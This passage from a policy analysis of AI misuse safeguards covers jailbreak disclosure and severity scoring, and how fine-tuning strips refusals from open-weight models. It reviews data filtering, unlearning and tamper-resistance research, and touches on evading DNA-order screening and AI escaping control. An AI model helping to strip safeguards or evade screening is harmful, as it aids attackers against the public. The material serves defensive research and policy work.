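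In another example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but the operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

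Much of this took place outside ChatGPT, so OpenAI could close the accounts but not shut down the research centre or retract the articles. It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed, because forgers and fake journalists existed long before chatbots.

Threat reports can't show how much misuse a company missed. If a company bans 100 malicious accounts, there may have been 110 in total, or 10,000. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a change in what the company chooses to publish. A fall could mean attackers gave up, learned to avoid detection or moved to another model, including an open-weight one they can run privately.

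Developers could supply part of the missing information by testing their own monitoring. NIST recommends regularly red-teaming detection systems as well as models. If testers secretly ran 50 imitation campaigns and the monitors detected 30, the developer would have a rough detection rate of 60% for that kind of campaign. The rate for real attackers could be lower, since they may be more careful than the testers, but the estimate would still be more informative than a count of bans.

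### Rewarding people who find weaknesses

Outsiders often find flaws that a developer has missed. The AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities during joint biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Independent researchers can do similar work only if the developer doesn't treat them as attackers, because testing safeguards means sending the requests that the monitors are meant to detect.

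Under NIST's Objective 6, the developer publishes a disclosure policy that tells researchers how to report a flaw and how the developer will respond, promises not to sue or ban those who follow the policy in good faith, and pays bounties, as software companies have long done for ordinary bugs. NIST also wants developers to protect and reward anyone who reports misuse, and to deal promptly with concerns from employees and the public. The promise not to sue or ban covers only researchers who follow the disclosure policy, so a very restrictive policy could still discourage criticism.

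Jailbreaks are harder to fix cleanly than software bugs, which a patch can often remove completely with little inconvenience to users. In June 2026, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary coding.

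The dispute also exposed a lack of agreement on how to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of its other scores.

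This scale applies marginal risk to a single flaw, and it has the same problem that the baseline changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the vulnerability. The scale can help a developer decide what to repair first, but a series of low scores wouldn't show that the total danger is low.

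### Privacy, blocked work and trust in the developer

A developer can see patterns of misuse only if it keeps records. Anthropic required that all business traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be retained for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Those promises limit abuse by staff, but a hospital or law firm may be unable to let an outside company keep its records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that the arrangement brings safety monitoring close to potential government access.

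Anthropic responded in September with a service for businesses that runs automated monitoring on the customer's own cloud. Anthropic doesn't retain the data but still analyses some of it, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. This should suit customers with strict confidentiality rules, but it may make it harder to notice an attacker who works across several customers' systems.

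Blocked work is a more immediate problem for biologists and security professionals. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called Fable 5's safeguards overeager and imprecise, although he noted that customers could keep using Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files and web pages that the model reads, so a document can trigger a switch even if the user's question is harmless.

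Blocking only harmful biology requests is difficult because beneficial research can involve dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and argued that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the rules and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the change did little for professional researchers without special access.

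Security professionals have gained more, because Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities. It kept the block on searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often, and later applied the same rule to Fable 5.1. The company also reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it counts only uses that the classifier was not meant to block, which excludes penetration testers blocked on purpose.

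Users also have to trust the developer's account of how well its safeguards and monitoring work. After a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the published examples didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. That distinction is reasonable, since embarrassing answers aren't always dangerous, but it lets the company that sells the model decide what counts as a failure.

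Anthropic has promised US government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it reports that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Its announcement did not include the tests behind that finding. AISI's published estimates of the effort needed to jailbreak a model are more useful to someone choosing between services, because AISI doesn't sell one.

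## Building safeguards into published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on the classifiers, account checks and reviewers that protect a closed service. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published companion classifiers for others to run alongside their open-weight models, but a malicious user can choose not to run them. Only safeguards built into the weights reach every user, and these usually consist mainly of refusal training.

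### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but does little to erase it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model often only remove its refusals, because the model had already learned much of the harmful knowledge in its original training.

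In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They graded each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher grades for more specific and convincing help. Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, could be made to give answers graded above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, proved about as vulnerable in a smaller trial. The results show that refusals rarely survive a deliberate attempt to remove them, though they don't show whether anyone could commit a crime with the answers.

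Many attackers don't even have to do this work themselves, because once one person has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, anyone can download it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models without their safeguards, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

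### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal it. An attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which takes more data and more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

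Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks, so the program kept them.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and judged whether they covered dangerous biology or merely shared its vocabulary.

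Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged. This removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones, about 8% of all documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the researchers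 found no loss of ability.

The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering therefore also protects against customers who accidentally weaken a model.

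But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models originally trained on. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such retraining run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of training is small and think finding good data could be the bigger obstacle. The benchmark and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be, though, and one group could collect it and share the retrained model with everyone else.

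Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker who has the right paper can therefore still ask the model to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could simply read the paper. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may have the paper and still need help to understand it.

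The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. In short experiments, they eliminated most of the advantage of a *Deep Ignorance* model. Their result is a good reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum. Filtering can still help, since an attacker has to find suitable data and retrain the model.

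### More precise filters

Discarding a whole document wastes useful text when only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

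The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of only about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology but none in other subjects. Its developers could still train it to refuse medical questions, and it learned to do so better than the unfiltered model. Refusal matters because a model that lacks knowledge may otherwise invent an answer.

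Any filter will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce the damage. Training confines a topic to a chosen group of weights, which the developer then sets to zero, removing most of what the model learned about the topic. This worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled. Another advantage, Maiwald and colleagues note, is that one training run can produce two models. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted biologists through a service and publish the weights of the reduced one.

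The same researchers tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and help scientists design new ones. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights and left viral proteins out of the training data. The models became worse at tasks involving these proteins but stayed about as good at most others, and the effect grew with model size. But retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most viral sequences are public, so a lack of data would hardly slow an attacker here, though it might in other areas of biology. The researchers suggest that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

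Filtering has other drawbacks. A developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. The developer must also decide what information to keep out of the public version of a model, and this will probably affect more people than biologists. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that the same filters can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Other companies that train on the filtered data may unknowingly build models with the same gaps. Publishing the filtering rules would let outsiders check for these gaps, but a full list of the removed documents would also show attackers which ones to look for.

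### Unlearning dangerous knowledge afterwards

A developer can try to remove some of a trained model's knowledge through unlearning, which costs far less than training a new model. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted topic, and otherwise keeps them close to their original values. A related method called circuit breaking pushes the numbers for harmful text away from their original pattern.

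Unlearning can work well against people who only write prompts. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking beat filtering on multiple-choice questions. It also stopped models from answering questions about dangerous biology when the answer was in the prompt, which filtering could not do. Combining the two methods gave the best overall protection. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text.

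The main weakness of unlearning is that it tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Rathi and Radford found that fine-tuning could undo RMU with one-thirteenth of the text needed to undo their token filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, while other researchers have found in tests that the best withstand several hundred steps. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can usually run a few thousand. Unlearning is therefore more useful for a closed model, whose users can't retrain it freely, or as an addition to filtering.

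### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to prepare the model for attacks during training. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At each step, the training program simulates a short fine-tuning attack and measures how harmful the attacked model has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will achieve less. Following the description by Kuo and colleagues, and with simpler symbols, training tries to minimise:

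**L(θ) = average over attacks *a* of H(a(θ)) + λ × R(θ)**

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *a(θ)* for the weights after a simulated attack.
- *H* is high if the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal.
- *R* is high if the protected model has become worse at harmless text or processes it differently from the original.
- *λ* sets how much the developer cares about preserving ordinary abilities.

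A large *λ* protects the model's usefulness but limits how well it can resist attacks. The average covers only the attacks that the developer chose to simulate, so a different method could still succeed even when the average is low.

A later method, SEAM, tries to make tampering damage the model. Training favours weights for which changes that improve harmful answers also worsen harmless ones. It does this by minimising cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵦ), where *g*ₕ and *g*ᵦ are the gradients for harmful and harmless answers, which show how the error on each changes as the weights change. If the cosine is close to −1, the gradients point in opposite directions, and an attacker who improves the model's harmful answers should leave it bad at everything else.

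O'Brien and colleagues report that two independent groups of researchers found that TAR withstood fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable. O'Brien's team left it out of their own experiments for these reasons and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also found that a model protected with TAR had a worst-case harmfulness grade 0.12 lower than the unprotected version, but scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model, partly because it no longer followed the answer format. The same year, Kuo and colleagues got past both TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning the models.

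These defences did better against weaker attacks. When only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training was short, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness grade after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful, but it offers little protection against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

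### Suppressing knowledge during training

Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might last longer if developers applied them during the original training. In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this idea in *DETER*, again with medicine as the stand-in. They first removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reverse step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Removing the documents keeps the model from learning from them directly, and the reverse steps counteract some of what it picks up from the remaining text.

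The researchers then measured how much medical text it took to make each model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
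| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Suppression did some damage to the model's performance on biology but had little effect on general text. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels, and about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. After much longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

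These token counts are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer hard questions about them. The models also differed in size and training. The table therefore helps compare the four safeguards with each other, but it can't show how long any of them would protect a model against a real attacker.

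### Why biology suits these methods better than hacking

Specialised biological knowledge is a good target for filtering because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model can lack most knowledge of dangerous viruses and still write software, translate letters and explain how cells divide. Filtering mostly disadvantages people whose work requires similar knowledge, such as virologists and vaccine researchers, and they could use a closed model under supervision.

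Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and notice where it could go wrong, which is also how it fixes bugs. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but a good programming model could work out much of the missing material. Removing enough programming text to prevent this would ruin the model for its most popular uses and take a tool away from defenders. Casper and colleagues list skills like these, whose harmful and beneficial uses are closely intertwined, among the unsolved problems for filtering.

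In earlier tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses such as misusing tools. A developer that fixes those weaknesses to improve the model's programming will probably also make it better at hacking. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from published corrections to the code, so it didn't need to have learned the flaws in training. Filtering training data can't prevent this, just as it couldn't stop the *Deep Ignorance* models from using the abstracts in their prompts. Installing security updates quickly is likely to help more against hacking than anything a developer can remove from the weights.

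Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that requires little knowledge. When earlier researchers removed abusive and toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, possibly because a model needs some examples of abuse to recognise and reject it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest using filtering to remove precise scientific and technical knowledge, but not to prevent tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

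Even in biology, how well filtering works depends on what is removed. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give more lasting protection, while filtering out a niche scientific topic does not. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Small amounts of text left after filtering can also add up. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

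It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on much larger models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than 100 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. In the experiments on medicine and proteins, filtering became more effective as models grew. But a larger model may need fewer examples to learn a subject, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models will require stricter filters. They also know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is worse at finding and using information about it online. If it is, filtering would offer some protection even when the model can search the web.

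### What developers have adopted

Filtering is the only one of the three approaches that developers commonly report using. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, one from each organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety:

| What the report contained | Models |
|---|---|
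| A dedicated section | IBM's Granite 3.3 |
| A paragraph | OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, Microsoft's Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 |
| Nothing | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 |

Some of the six described data for later safety training rather than a filter on the original training data, so fewer than six may have removed dangerous knowledge. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model. Developers may have used methods they didn't report, and the survey doesn't cover the leading open-weight models of 2026.

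Developers of specialised biology models have adopted filtering more deliberately. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Both developers could define the dangerous material by the organism it came from, which is much easier than sorting web pages by how much they might help an attacker.

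Developers of general-purpose models have less reason to filter their data carefully. A better filter costs money and may weaken the model, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be the developer's customers. Outsiders also find it hard to reward good work, because many reports omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering. NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions, so even a developer that published these details could not yet show how long its filter would delay a capable attacker.

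## Limiting misuse after weights are published

Once weights are public, no single organisation has the control that the developer of a closed model has, but several can help limit misuse. NIST describes roles for eight groups besides the developer: cloud providers, hosting platforms, companies that adapt or deploy models, app stores and similar platforms, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. How much each group can do depends on whether an attacker needs something it provides. Someone who makes abusive images on a laptop needs little more than a website to download the model from, while someone who wants to make a virus also needs materials from a supplier.

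### What the developer can still do

NIST advises developers to plan how reports of misuse will affect their next model, since they may be unable to reduce access to the current one. Developers can also pass the reports to hosting platforms and tell companies that deploy the model which safeguards to add.

The reports will be incomplete, partly because users can switch off watermarks, the hidden patterns that identify a model's output (*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). A company that receives a convincing phishing email may never learn which model wrote it.

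The developer can also publish a safer version. Companies that want the newest model will switch to it, which gives their customers a model with better safeguards. An attacker can keep the old version or retrain the new one to remove its safeguards, and may prefer the new one if it is also more capable.

### What licences forbid

Some licences place no limits on use. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people do almost anything with the files. Other licences list forbidden uses. The original licence for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, prohibits using it to exploit or harm minors, and anyone who distributes a modified version must pass that restriction on.

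A malicious user can ignore a licence's terms because they have no technical effect on the weights. To enforce them, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person and sue in a country whose courts will act. Someone making images of child abuse already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence.

Licence terms and platform rules matter more when a host enforces them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's voice. He said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. Similar models of President Biden stayed online. The case shows that a host can enforce someone else's licence, but may do so selectively. Licences also give companies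 with assets and a reputation to lose a reason to comply, but few such companies plan serious crimes.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A well-documented case from the related trade in models that imitate real people shows what happens when a host removes such models.

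Civitai is a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. In 2023 it let users offer rewards for new models, including models of specific people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one request that targeted a person with no significant public presence online. Civitai's rules forbade non-consensual sexual images, but 404 Media found that users could combine a model of a real person with a separate pornographic one. A host that checks one file at a time can miss this, because each may look acceptable alone.

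Several groups were able to notice the misuse. OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's image generator on Amazon's servers, handled the prompts, and 404 Media reported that its executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Journalists noticed by examining the site and its users' conversations on the chat service Discord. The developer of the underlying image model received neither the prompts nor the images.

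Civitai could remove the models, and in May 2025 it announced a ban on all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. NIST's eight groups do not include payment companies, even though these companies could threaten Civitai's income in a way that no licence did.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. 404 Media found that users organised on Discord, downloaded the files and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could delete those copies but not the ones on people's own computers, and anyone who had a copy could upload it again. Hosts could share digital fingerprints of banned files and block exact copies automatically, although changing a few weights would produce a new fingerprint.

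Tools for making sexual deepfakes remain a problem on Hugging Face. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the European non-profit AI Forensics found such tools on the platform. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts this hosting with an article in which the company's own executives called for an end to deepfake pornography.

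Removal can still reduce abuse, because many people will use only what they can find easily. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few open-weight models, including Wan 2.x and HunyuanVideo, whose variants spread largely through a few platforms such as Civitai. If a few developers filtered sexual material out of their training data and a few hosts enforced their rules, abusers would have fewer convenient tools. The effect would depend on how many abusers took the trouble to move elsewhere, as Civitai's archivists did.

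The police have to deal with the rest. They can investigate people who share illegal images, ask platforms for account records and seize computers. But when someone generates images privately, the police may have nothing to investigate until the images reach somebody else. Physical controls don't help either, because the abuser needs no special materials.

### Cloud companies, application builders and app stores

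NIST asks cloud providers mainly to protect weights from theft. Once a model is published, this security protects only versions that are still private, such as a company's fine-tuned one. A provider can also check who its customers are, refuse those it has reason to suspect, and act on reports of abuse. These measures matter most for very large models, which few people own the hardware to run, and do little about image models that run on a laptop. Monitoring customers more closely would intrude on their privacy.

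A company that builds an application on an open-weight model can protect its service with the same filters and account checks that developers of closed models use. NIST suggests that the company start with the original developer's information about risks, then manage the risks specific to its product. If the company fine-tunes the model, it also needs to test it again, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks.

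App stores can refuse or remove apps designed to undress people in photographs and require other apps to have filters. This protects people from abuse by users who want a simple tool on their phone. It doesn't affect websites, or programs that users install from outside the store.

### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

Some of the best defences take effect at a later step in the threat profile and work no matter which model the attacker used, or whether he used one. NIST recommends that developers help improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the security of software and protection against fraud.

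A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and, if it finds a match, check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. A customer can get around this screening by splitting a sequence among several suppliers or finding one that does not screen. If nine of ten suppliers screen their orders, someone who picks a supplier at random has a 90% chance of being screened, but someone who knows which supplier does not screen can avoid it entirely. Getting the last supplier to screen may therefore do more against a careful attacker than recruiting the first nine.

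The main defence for software is to find and fix flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also argues that this lag gives time to prepare, but for AI systems that escape human control. It calls deliberate misuse by people more troubling.

Fraud controls can work even if nobody can tell that a message is fake. A company can require employees to call back on a known number when someone who sounds like the chief executive orders an urgent transfer. This defeats a cloned voice as well as a human impersonator. A bank can delay large payments to new recipients for the same reason, though such rules also delay legitimate payments.

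Governments can support all three defences by setting standards or paying for them. NIST also gives agencies two tasks that companies can't perform: studying the most sensitive risks in classified settings and enforcing criminal law. The main weakness of these outside defences is that they protect only specific targets. They don't help the victim of a fake sexual image, because making the image is itself harmful.

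### The Belfer Center's terrorism study

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could together contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what could have led to it. The paper outlines two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

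In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the study, which counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. Casper expects the first such incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

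This prediction is harder to disprove than it may seem, because the main alternative is a well-protected closed model, and after an attack people would probably conclude that the model had been poorly protected. A fair test would require specifying beforehand which closed models count as well protected. The prediction also doesn't show how much of the danger comes from publishing weights. In their earlier work on open-weight risk, Casper and colleagues said it was unclear how much risk such models would add compared with closed ones.

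Evidence since then points to both closed and open-weight models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An attack takes several more steps than a plan, and the finding doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a search engine offers. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they began using AI years ago. A pilot benchmark described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left in modified open-weight models.

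Other analysts object to the focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance and to hire terrorism experts. A bombing that killed 60 people would meet the Belfer threshold for deaths, but the Belfer predictions don't cover bombings. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If so, harm could grow considerably without any single major event. This is a good reason to track smaller incidents as well as rare attacks that could kill far more people.

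### Does restriction push misuse out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Much of his concern is with countries that can't train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. He expects that without downloadable models, people elsewhere would depend more on foreign services, turn to suppliers outside Western rules or use AI through informal channels that nobody audits.

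His evidence for this displacement is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting weights would lead to more misuse.

For that to happen, displacement would have to be almost complete. Let *c* be the share of would-be misusers whom somebody catches when models are openly available, and *d* the share who find another route after a restriction. If nobody catches anyone on the hidden routes, restriction increases misuse only when:

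**d > 1 − c**

If open distribution lets hosts and police stop 5% of misusers, restricting models would increase misuse only if *d*, the share of misusers who find another route, were above 95%. If *d* were only 70%, misuse would fall. But *d* could be close to 100% if one country restricted its models while equally good foreign ones remained available. The calculation also leaves out the benefits that legitimate users would lose under restriction.

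The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a similar case about closed models. It argues that Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives gained when US export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026. That is plausible for paying customers but is little evidence about attackers. Gomes's claim is narrower than his title suggests, because he accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

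### Putting controls in the chips

Gomes would move the controls to hardware, because governments can trace and inspect chips but not copies of a file. Similarly, according to Just Security, export controls on chipmaking equipment still cause costly delays, but controls on widely shared models are unlikely to succeed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints.

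One design Gomes discusses, FlexHEG, would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether its use follows agreed rules. The chip could then produce a signed record, known as an attestation, showing for example that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model or the data. He proposes starting with three rules:

- Chips record every training run above a set amount of computing.
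- The most capable models run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copies.
- Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a deadline.

Gomes acknowledges that older chips would keep working for years without these controls, but notes that the world also phased out ozone-damaging chemicals gradually. He says machines without an internet connection could use licences that expire unless renewed. Existing processors can run programs in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read, but most of these areas are on ordinary processors. In one test he cites, AI chips ran models about 12 times faster on average than ordinary processors, so sealed areas suit only small models for now.

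A more basic problem is that his first rule would miss the kind of tampering that matters most here. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service. He criticises EU rules for missing changes this small, but his own rule would miss them too because it records only large training runs. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would mean recording an enormous amount of ordinary work.

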